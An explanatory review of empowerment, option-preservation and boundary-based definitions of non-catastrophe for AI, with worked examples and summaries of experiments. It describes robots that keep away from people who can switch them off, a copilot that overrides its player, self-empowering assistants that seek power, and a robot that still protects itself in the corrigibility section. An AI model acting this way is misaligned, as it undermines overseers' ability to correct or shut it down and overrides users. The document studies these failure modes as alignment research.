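# Human empowerment, open options and boundary respect as definitions of non-catastrophe for AI

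## What it means to define non-catastrophe without listing values

An AI system that acts on a large scale needs some standard for the outcomes it must avoid. The obvious standard is a description of what people value, and much research on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) looks for ways to write that description down or have a machine learn it. A smaller group of researchers defines an acceptable outcome by its structure, without listing what people want. Their definitions refer to what people can bring about, which futures remain reachable, or whether anything has intruded into people's bodies, homes and institutions.

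Such definitions are value-light but not value-free. A definition that lists no values can still rest on judgements about what matters, hidden in a parameter or in the choice of what to measure. The main question about all of these definitions is how much they rely on such judgements. They also aim only to rule out catastrophe, so a world with disease, boredom and bad government can still count as a non-catastrophe if the people in it are alive and able to change things.

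### Why leave values out

In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) explained why an engineer cannot simply program this law into a robot. Courts argue case by case over what "harm" means, so there is no agreed meaning for a machine to apply. A robot also senses the world differently from a person, so someone would have to translate even simple concepts into terms it can detect. Part of this objection is weaker now that large language models handle everyday uses of the word well. But the word is still ambiguous, and even lawyers, who understand the language perfectly, disagree about what it covers.

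A machine could instead infer values from what people do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this on the grounds that human goals change and that behaviour does not identify them. Suppose Ana's household robot sees her walk to the kitchen every evening at six. She may be hungry, she may want company, or the kitchen may be the only room where she cannot hear the traffic. All three explanations fit what the robot has seen equally well, and watching more evenings like these will not show which is right.

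*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) also raises the concern that an AI could be dangerous while it is still learning human values. People act on their values imperfectly, so a machine that studies behaviour needs assumptions about which acts express a value and which are mistakes. Programmers would adjust those assumptions by trial and error, sometimes without noticing, because correcting an "obvious" error in the data already assumes which acts are mistakes. Until they finish, the AI does not have the right aim, but it is already learning how people react, which gives it power over them.

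This argument supports value-light definitions less clearly than it first seems to. The same paper ranks knowledge of people's values as safer for a constrained AI to have than knowledge of their behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's AI forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it has the more dangerous kind of knowledge, because it contains a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have.

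People's values also drift, which is central to Cannell's case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argued that an AI that fixes today's values in place may preserve values people would have outgrown, whereas more health, wealth and influence would serve almost any values they come to hold. He concluded that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the values most likely to drift also decide what kind of civilisation the future contains, and that people care a great deal how those values change. His objection is strong against an AI whose whole purpose is to empower people, but weaker against one that only has to leave them in a position to decide.

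Disagreement between people would be a reason for restraint even if machines could learn values perfectly. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, assumes that developers have more or less solved alignment and asks what the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should then do. He proposes a "night watchman" that stops invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of unapproved rivals, and leaves most other questions to later negotiation. He thinks the United States and China could both accept such a system because both have an interest in keeping the peace at a dangerous time. He also expects so limited a role to leave the long-term future open. Even the limits of this role are contested, and Neyman concedes that China might demand an exception for Taiwan. The philosopher Will MacAskill has a related reason for restraint,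 according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview. Past utopias soon looked dystopian, and nobody yet knows what an ideal future is, so MacAskill would aim for a way station from which society can still change course.

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), whose title borrows the software term "minimum viable product", argues that the first powerful AI needs only the part of ethics that ensures safety. People can work on the rest once the risk of extinction has passed. This assumes that the safety part can be cleanly separated from everything else people care about, which nobody has shown.

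### Three families of proposals

The oldest family measures power over outcomes. It began in artificial life research, as an attempt to find one quantity behind the many things organisms strive for. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) observed in *Keep Your Options Open* that sugar gives a bacterium roughly what rank gives a chimpanzee and money gives a person, a wider range of things it can do next. They called their measure of this control "empowerment". At first it served as a drive for the agent itself, giving a simulated creature with no task a reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and Polani then proposed that a robot should also protect the empowerment of the human beside it. Heitzig and Potham later replaced the original measure with one based on the goals a person could attain.

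Proposals about open options focus on which options an action removes. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim was to act so as to increase the number of choices. Board game programmers have applied the same idea. Klyubin and colleagues note that in Othello, a player with more legal moves tends to be in the better position. Economists have long put a value on postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. In AI safety, researchers turned the idea into penalties for side effects. One penalizes an agent for making some state of the world unreachable, and another for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Heitzig and Potham object that both penalties measure the options left to the AI, when the concern is the options left to people.

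The third family of definitions is based on intact boundaries. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch set it out in a series of essays from 2022. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) repeats his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. On this view, an assault is wrong because something has crossed into the victim without permission, and an observer can detect the crossing without knowing what the victim likes. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has since made boundaries part of a plan for safe AI.

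### A house with four doors

All three families describe the world with the same few terms, which Ana's house can illustrate. Ana stands in a hall with doors to the kitchen, the study, the garden and the street. The robot can lock or unlock a door, or build a new one that leads somewhere else. It does not know where Ana wants to go today.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, in whatever detail the model includes. Here a state records where Ana is (the hall or one of four destinations) and whether each door is locked, which gives 5 × 16 = 80 states before the robot builds anything. An *action* is something Ana or the robot can do in one step, such as turning a handle or bolting a door. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

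The AI's *world model* describes which states can follow from which actions, and how likely each state is. In the house example, it is a short table. For a real household it would have to cover illness, visitors and the weather, and for an AI with influence over a whole society, it would have to cover all of that society. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, assumes for theoretical convenience that the AI already has a decent world model. Some proposals also need a *human model*, which predicts how a person with a given goal would act.

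*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing tells an observer, on average, about another. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose all four doors are open and Ana chooses each equally often. An observer who has not seen her choice needs two such questions to find out where she ended up, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. An observer who saw which handle she turned has no uncertainty left. The difference, 2 bits, is the mutual information between her action A and the later state S′:

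I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H stands for uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over outcomes with probabilities p. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the robot locks two doors and Ana is equally likely to choose either of the others, the figure falls to 1 bit. If only one door is open and she cannot choose to stay in the hall, the figure is zero, because she has to go through that door and the observer learns nothing from her action.

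Unreliable doors count for less. If two doors are open but a faulty electronic lock releases the wrong one a quarter of the time, Ana's choice still affects where she goes, but the uncertainty that remains after she chooses is −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼), or about 0.81 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the 1 bit that two reliable doors provide.

The mutual information also depends on Ana's habits. If she always goes to the garden, it is zero even with every door open, because an observer who expects this learns nothing by watching her. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest value that any way of choosing could produce. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, writes this as a maximum over the probabilities of an agent's actions.

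The same house shows how a person can lose power while her options stay open. If the robot carries Ana through a door it picks at random, all four destinations are still possible, so the count of reachable futures does not change. But her choice no longer affects where she goes, so her power over the outcome is zero.

Cannell describes a simulated experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant on a grid opened a door for another agent without any information about that agent's reward.

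### Targets and floors

How a robot behaves depends on whether its designers use the measure as a target, which the robot tries to make as large as possible, or as a floor, which it must not let the measure fall below while it does other work. If the target is the number of Ana's options, the robot always has a reason to build more doors. Sixteen reliable doors give her 4 bits, thirty-two give her 5, and the job is never finished. With a floor of 2 bits, four reliable doors are enough, and the robot can move on to other work, such as cooking dinner.

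Heitzig and Potham use human power as a target, but they soften it so that better actions become more probable and no action becomes certain. Dalrymple's formula for a night watchman works as a floor. As the essay on MVP morality quotes it, the system's score is the minimum, over all citizens, of how far their boundaries are violated and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. Violations count as negative and their absence as zero, so the AI can't raise its score any further once the worst-off citizen is safe and supplied. Until then, it raises its score by helping whoever is worst off.

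A definition of non-catastrophe needs a threshold of this kind, because the rule "more power is better" only ranks outcomes and does not identify which are disasters. Suppose one plan raises Ana's power from 0.1 bits to 0.2, and another lowers it from 10 bits to 9. The rule ranks the first change above the second, even though the first leaves her close to helpless and the second is a minor nuisance. Adding up power across people makes this worse, since a large gain for some can hide one person's complete loss. Heitzig and Potham design their total to limit such trades, but it does not set a level below which nobody may fall.

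A floor needs a duration and a tolerated probability as well as a level. It needs a duration because a robot that bolts the street door for ten seconds while a lorry passes produces the same reading during that time as one that bolts it for good. It needs a tolerated probability because every plan in an uncertain world has some chance of breaching the floor. The AI must also be able to meet the floor. If there is a fire behind the study door, a robot that must keep four doors open has no permitted way to shut it. Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions) covers some of this. He conjectures that there is a set of human-understandable features such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and that an AI could keep them there. Adding prohibitions makes the first part of the conjecture easier to satisfy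 and the second harder.

The weakness of a floor, compared with a target, is that it permits everything above it. A robot with a floor of 2 bits may reduce Ana from ten doors to four whenever that helps with its other work. Raising the floor to whatever she has today would prevent this, but it would also make the current arrangement of the house the standard, including any parts of it that were unjust or accidental. Someone has to choose the level, because the mathematics of bits doesn't determine it.

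### Three questions for every proposal

A proposal that doesn't require the robot to find out what Ana wants may still require it to know in detail how she thinks. The robot needs to know which doors exist and where they lead. It also needs to know if Ana has forgotten the garden door or cannot reach its handle, which requires at least some model of her.

The measure could count doors, rooms, goals Ana might have, or unwelcome entries into the house, and each choice gives the robot different reasons to act. If a broom cupboard replaced the street, the calculation would still give 2 bits, though Ana could no longer leave home.

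The cupboard is one case where the measure gives the wrong result. Dalrymple described another, against his own approach, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). A patient agrees to an operation for cancer, but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the surgeon from cutting the skin.

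## Measuring how much a person's actions control the outcome

Ana's 2 bits of power in the house with four open doors are a simple case of a general quantity. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took it from the theory of communication, where engineers calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry at best. They treated an agent's actions as the message and its later perceptions as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

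E = max I(Aⁿ; S′), over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterward. In Ana's house, the maximum matches the earlier results of 2 bits with four working doors and 1 bit with two. If the faulty lock on two open doors releases the wrong one 10% of the time instead of 25%, her empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, still a loss of almost half compared with a working lock.

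The maximum matters when choosing every action equally often is not the most informative way to act. Suppose two of the four doors open into the same kitchen. If Ana picks each door equally often, she reaches the kitchen half the time and the other two rooms a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for finding the maximum, shifts probability towards actions with more distinctive results. Reaching the kitchen resolves 1 bit of uncertainty and reaching another room resolves 2, so the algorithm doubles the weight on each kitchen door and quadruples the weight on each of the others. After rescaling, each kitchen door has a probability of 1/6 and each other door 1/3. The three rooms are now equally likely, and the result is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The second kitchen door doesn't change this maximum, since Ana would get the same result with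 only one.

Klyubin and his co-authors chose the agent's own sensors as the end of the channel because they wanted a drive that an organism could calculate using only the information available to it. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives the effect, it doesn't count as control, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. This choice is risky when an AI uses the measure to protect someone else. If the robot put a headset on Ana that showed her a convincing house and responded to her movements, her perceived control would stay at 2 bits even though she controlled nothing in the real house.

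Measuring the state of the world avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which differences between states count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These lead to the same outcome if the model records only the visible page, but to two different outcomes if it also records the hands.

### Replacing Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes a quantity for the robot to maximize in place of each of Asimov's laws. It replaces the ban on harming people with the human's empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's senses. It replaces self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment, and obedience with "transfer empowerment", the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that maximizes transfer empowerment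 stays where the human can affect it and responds to the human consistently, so people can learn to direct it.

Salge and Polani illustrated the idea with small simulations. In one, a laser stops a person from passing but does not harm the robot, which can stand in the beam. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the laser, but only if the person is close enough to walk past. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them and gets in the way. The robot had no rule about lasers, but its world model had to include the fact that the beam stops people.

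Another simulation shows a conflict between the three quantities. The robot shuts down automatically whenever a person comes within a fixed distance, which reduces its own empowerment to zero. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from the people who can switch it off. Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, because it is highest in a ring around the person where one step decides whether the robot keeps running. Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared variable is limited, so one side can gain it only if the other loses some. Designers have to choose how much weight to give the robot's own empowerment, and for a far more capable system, that means choosing how hard it should resist being switched off.

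The measure also depends on what the robot expects people to do. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which an empowerment-driven companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every action of the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The developers fixed this by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would not kill it. The assumption is reasonable, but it is a belief about the player's intentions, and the measure was meant to work without such beliefs.

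Salge and Polani call the time horizon the central free parameter. If the robot looks one step ahead, locking the street door removes one of four outcomes and reduces Ana's empowerment by 0.42 bits. If it looks an hour ahead, and Ana could reach thirteen places by way of the street in that time, the same lock leaves her three possible places instead of sixteen and reduces her empowerment by 2.4 bits. A longer horizon would also distinguish the street from a broom cupboard, which leads nowhere else. But Salge and Polani think their method works best for avoiding obstruction with immediate consequences, and they do not claim to offer a complete ethics for robots. They compare the long-term problem to environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to limit damage later.

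### A cheap estimate and a lunar lander

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With six possible actions at each step, there are more than 3,000 trillion different sequences of twenty actions. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that could learn while a person was using it, so they replaced channel capacity with a much cheaper proxy. From the current state, the computer simulates a handful of random action sequences, records where each one ends, and calculates the variance of the end points. The assistant's reward is then

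R = R_original + c × (estimated human empowerment)

where R_original covers the rest of the job and c sets the weight on empowerment.

Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are or who controls them. Four rooms at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor have a variance of 1.25 and give Ana 2 bits, while two rooms at 0 and 10 metres have a variance of 25 and give her only 1 bit. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. They tested it in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. When the person started in the centre, the assistant using the proxy freed them in all 100 trials, but they took 6.7 steps on average to reach their goal,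 against 4.8 when the assistant counted distinct outcomes directly.

The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, without knowing how they differed. Both copilots could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site, and only one had the empowerment bonus in its reward. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with that copilot and 17% with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with it too, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

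Empowerment was only a small addition to the reward, with a weight c of 0.001. Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right place, so the designers had already told them what the player wanted. When Du and colleagues raised c too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to more places than one on the ground. The empowerment bonus improved the landing rate because another part of the reward favoured landing.

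### What a person could do and what she does

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different quantity, *effective empowerment*. It drops the maximum and measures the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, based on how the person and the assistant actually behave. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how far ahead it tends to be. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of these values over time, so it has a reason to prepare situations in which the person's actions will matter.

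If Ana always goes to the garden, her effective empowerment is zero, although her empowerment is still 2 bits. Effective empowerment is more practical because an assistant can estimate it from observed behaviour, without working out what would happen if Ana did things she never does. But it doesn't protect options she leaves unused. If the robot locked the kitchen, the study and the street, her effective empowerment would still be zero.

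Effective empowerment can even reward the robot for getting in Ana's way. Suppose the robot locks the door to the garden, the one place she wants to go. She has no favourite among the other three rooms, so she now chooses between them at random. Her effective empowerment rises from zero to 1.58 bits. Her empowerment in the original sense falls from 2 bits to 1.58, which at least reflects the loss.

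Myers and his co-authors estimate effective empowerment with contrastive learning, a technique that trains a neural network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The system records a situation, the actions of the person and the assistant, and a state that followed some time later. It learns to match that later state to its own past among many others. One network makes the match with knowledge of the person's action, and another makes it without. After enough training, the difference between their scores approximates

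log [P(later state | situation, both actions) / P(later state | situation, assistant's action)]

up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information. For the two faulty doors, with Ana choosing each equally often, a correct opening gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits and a wrong one gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, as before. The assistant then learns by trial and error to act so that this number is high.

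### A guarantee about average reward

A person's influence on the future is useful to her only if she can use it to get what she wants. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, e is about 2.718, and β describes how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If β is 5 and E is 1 bit (0.69 in the formula's natural-logarithm units), J must be at least 0.45.

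The theorem needs four assumptions. The person's possible goals must be spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. Some combination of behavior by the person and the assistant must give every state a chance of occurring. The person must choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), and the horizon must be long enough. The proof has two steps. First, over a long horizon, the person's actions can carry no more information about the future than about her goal. Second, if her actions carry a lot of information about her goal, some of them must be worth much more to her than others, which puts a lower limit on her reward.

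The assumption that goals are evenly spread rules out the garden door problem, because an assistant gains nothing by closing off a room when each room is someone's goal. Real people's goals aren't evenly spread, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive and almost nobody wants to be locked up. Myers and colleagues say that for other distributions of goals, the objective would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. That correction would reintroduce information about human values.

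The bound also holds in only one direction, so high reward does not imply high effective empowerment. If the robot guessed where Ana was going and carried her there, her reward would be high but her effective empowerment would be zero. An average over goals can also be high even when someone with an unusual goal gets a bad result.

The assumption about reachable states is the most restrictive one for the question of catastrophe. In the proof, it leads to the result that the long-run chance of being in any given state doesn't depend on the present state or present actions. That is reasonable for a video-game kitchen, where the players can always start another dish. It fails in a world where one action can kill someone or destroy a city, because those effects do not fade.

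### Blocks and onions

Myers and colleagues first tested the method on the grid world with movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did as well as the variance proxy but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned much higher rewards, while the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks pass ingredients and dishes around a cramped kitchen. A program trained to imitate players took the place of the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

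| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, and also beat an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward. In one recorded game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full and adding to that one would have finished a dish sooner. The assistant followed its partner's lead because that gave the partner's action more effect on the outcome.

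These results are for an assistant helping one partner in a game that restarts after every failure. The method depends on those restarts, because the assistant learns by trial and error which situations leave the person with little influence. It would have to cause a disaster, probably many times, to learn from its own data that disasters disempower people. An AI that calculated empowerment from a world model could avoid having to cause one, but only if the model already predicted the disaster correctly.

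The experiments also contain only one person, so they leave open whose power should count and cannot show what an assistant would do to a bystander. Myers and colleagues add that changing a sign in the reward would produce an assistant that minimizes someone's power, and mention political opponents as possible victims. Even with the right sign, the objective can conflict with what a person wants. For example, a couple who want a child will have fewer choices about holidays if they have one, but an assistant should not try to stop them.

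### Leaving the important choices to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix whatever they guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

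The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the original continuation is at each possible length. It selects the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write only that much. In the simulated tests the threshold was about 80%, so if every token (a word or piece of a word) had a probability of 95%, the assistant would stop after four tokens. In the study with human programmers the threshold was about 6%, which would allow 54 such tokens.

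The method is only loosely connected to empowerment. A programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the future than the uncertainty about that token, so predictable text has low effective empowerment. But unpredictable text can have little effect too. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable "total", "sum" or "result" is hard to predict but makes almost no difference to the program. The method also needs a model that can predict what people will type. Ellis and colleagues did not give that model the task description. The assistant therefore does not need to be told this programmer's aim, but it relies heavily on what a language model has already learned, from large amounts of human writing, about what programmers usually try to do.

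In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems after Empower training and 7.0% with the best alternative. In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python exercises, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The comparison assistant was the same Llama model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

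Fourteen of the eighteen participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, so people seem to have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, rather than because it supplied more usable code. Since the comparison assistant had no training, the study cannot separate the effect of the empowerment objective from that of any training that makes suggestions shorter and more cautious. A bad suggestion in this setting wastes a few seconds of the programmer's time.

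Researchers can also apply the measure to the AI itself. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found, according to Ellis and colleagues, that agents' effective empowerment correlates strongly with their performance on web tasks. The measure could help researchers track how much power an AI system has without listing everything it might do with that power. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could also use the measure as a training objective, and that an assistant that learned to empower itself would seek power in general. A high score for the AI's empowerment would not show whether the people around it still had any control.

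## Counting the goals a person could reach

A person can have a lot of influence over her surroundings and still be unable to get anything she wants. Suppose the robot bolts all four doors in Ana's hall and gives her a panel of seven switches, each of which turns a small light on or off. At each step she can flip one switch or leave the panel alone, so in three steps she can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, and her channel capacity is 9 bits. If the robot instead opens the doors and disconnects the panel, her capacity is only 3.7 bits. Just thirteen histories are then possible, because she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay where she is.

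*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves a general version of this result. A robot that maximizes channel capacity prefers the panel by 5.3 bits, even if the four rooms are the only things Ana could want and the panel gets her into none of them.

Heitzig and Potham gave up channel capacity because it doesn't clearly correspond to what a person can attain. They built a measure that starts from goals, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who judged people's circumstances by what they can do and be. Their first version appeared in August 2025. The August 2026 revision derives most of the formula from axioms, which are explicit requirements that any acceptable measure must meet.

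### From goals to bits

A goal in this framework is a set of states. For example, the goal "Ana is in the garden" is the set of all 16 states of the house in which she is in the garden, whichever doors are locked. Every state must belong to at least one possible goal.

The measure excludes trivial differences, such as those between patterns of lights on the panel, only if whoever supplies this list of goals leaves them out. If every pattern counted as a separate goal, the panel would look valuable again. Three flips can produce 64 patterns, worth 6 bits to a person who makes no mistakes, while the open doors offer four rooms and the hall, worth 2.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham discuss making every state a goal so that nobody has to write the list, which would have this effect.

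The next quantity is *capability*, C, which measures how well Ana could attain one particular goal g from the present state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a goal Ana is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The expectation assumes that Ana acts as the human model predicts for someone who wants g, that the robot follows its own policy, and that other people pursue a mixture of the goals they might have.

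Most of the axioms for capability are modest. Capability may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It is 0 when the goal is out of reach and 1 only once the person has attained it. A better chance at the next step must raise it. If two situations share a possible next step, that step must not affect which situation ranks higher. These requirements still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons.

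Ana's goal-attainment power then adds up her capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, over all possible goals g

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and makes unreliable options count for less. Take ζ = 2, ignore the discount, and count only the rooms as goals. Two reliable doors give Ana log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Now suppose there are four rooms but only two actions, and each action sends her to one of a different pair of rooms on a coin toss. Her best chance of reaching any given room is one half, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because her action still determines which pair of rooms she might reach. With the faulty lock, which releases the wrong one of two doors 10% of the time, her goal-attainment power is log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

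This formula follows from several axioms. The names of the goals must not matter, a gain in any capability must increase power, and adding a goal that Ana cannot reach must change nothing. If her capability for some goal is the same in two situations, that goal must not affect which situation gives her more power. Any measure that meets these conditions is a sum over goals or an increasing function of one. Heitzig and Potham also require that shifting capability from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain increases her power. Chances of 90% and 10% therefore give her more power than two chances of 50%, so the robot has a reason to make Ana's likely goals more certain at the expense of her unlikely ones. Another requirement is that an equal delay to all goals never changes which situation ranks higher, and only C raised to a fixed exponent satisfies it. The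 logarithm follows from requiring that power add up when someone's life divides into two unconnected parts.

The axioms leave the value of ζ open. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If Ana fully controls which of k outcomes happens, her power is log₂ k, and if each outcome is equally likely whatever she does, her power is −log₂ k. But their own rule about covering every state excludes negative values. Under that rule the present state already belongs to some goal, so the sum is never less than 1. A later section discusses the consequences of choosing such parameters.

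### People who make mistakes

Channel capacity describes what an ideal user could do with the available actions. Suppose the robot swaps the wiring of two doors without telling Ana, so that the kitchen handle opens the study and vice versa. The capacity stays at 1 bit, since each handle still has a definite effect. If she has only one attempt, her capability for each room falls to zero, because she will turn the kitchen handle when she wants the kitchen and the study handle when she wants the study.

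To calculate this, the robot needs a human model, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes one. Sometimes Ana follows habits, including social norms. Otherwise, she chooses by the exponential rule from Myers and colleagues' theorem, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. The model also includes what she believes other people will do. The 2026 version keeps this model as an example in an appendix and assumes that designers will supply the human model.

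These mistakes limit how many options the robot should offer. Suppose it can give Ana a menu of any number of items, k, each of which achieves a different goal. If β is 3, the item she wants has weight e³, or about 20, and every other item has weight 1. Her chance of picking it is about 20/(20 + k − 1), which shrinks as the menu grows.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power | Power without mistakes |
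|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

Heitzig and Potham show that power peaks at about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

which is 19 in this example. A robot that maximized channel capacity would go on adding items for ever. Theirs would stop at 19, and if it found Ana facing a hundred doors it would have a reason to lock 81 of them.

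The best menu has about 6 items if β is 2 and about 54 if it is 4, so a modest error in estimating how carefully Ana chooses would make the number of options she is allowed several times too large or too small. The formula also assumes a single flat list. If the robot arranged the hundred doors along ten corridors with ten doors each, the same model would give Ana 3.4 bits, more than any flat list can. Putting up signs would therefore help Ana more than locking doors, although a robot that could only lock doors would still do it. A later section covers the empirical question of whether real people suffer from too many options in this way.

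### Asking again and making promises

Suppose Ana wants the robot either to prune the apple tree or to cut it down, and she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot can act at once or first ask her to confirm. If it asks, her order and her confirmation are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases they disagree, and she and the robot start again. Asking lowers the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

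Each question takes time, and eventually the delay outweighs the benefit of asking again. With a discount factor of 0.99, Ana's capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 paper's version of this example, the robot asks twice because the first round of questions is not discounted. Asking also stops being useful if people make very many mistakes, because they then often fail to confirm correct orders.

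This gives the robot a reason to check before an irreversible act, even without a rule requiring it to. But the calculation assumes that Ana's errors are independent slips of the tongue. If she has confused the apple tree with a dead one, she will confirm the wrong order every time the robot asks. The example also assumes that the robot has no interest in her later power. The 2025 paper notes that a robot with such an interest would ask more often, because she keeps the power to decide until it acts. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because she reaches no goal if her decision never takes effect.

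By a similar calculation, the robot has a reason to make binding promises. If it commits to a different task for each of two buttons and labels them, Ana presses the right one 95% of the time when β is 3, which gives her 0.86 bits of power. If it makes no promise, she can only guess, so each goal has a 50% chance of being reached and her power is −1 bit, even if the robot privately intends to respond to her choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, the robot does best to commit to whatever it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

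Under this measure, the robot can increase a confused or clumsy person's power by taking the decision away from her. If the robot picks a task itself, Ana's power is 0 bits, because one outcome is certain. That is higher than with unlabelled buttons. It is also higher than with labelled buttons for anybody who presses the intended one less than 71% of the time, since 2 × 0.71² is about 1.

The 2025 paper assumed that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it has not ruled out, which gives the robot an incentive to make promises. Heitzig and Potham wrote that they chose this assumption because it encourages the robot to commit itself, not because it is realistic. Their model of people was therefore partly a way to make the robot behave as its designers wished, and a more accurate model could have removed the good behaviour. The 2026 proof assumes only that people think anything the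 robot has not ruled out is possible.

### Allowing a pause but preventing destruction

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Unlike Salge and Polani, Heitzig and Potham do not make the robot's own power one of its aims. Their robot still often protects itself, because people who rely on its help would lose power without it.

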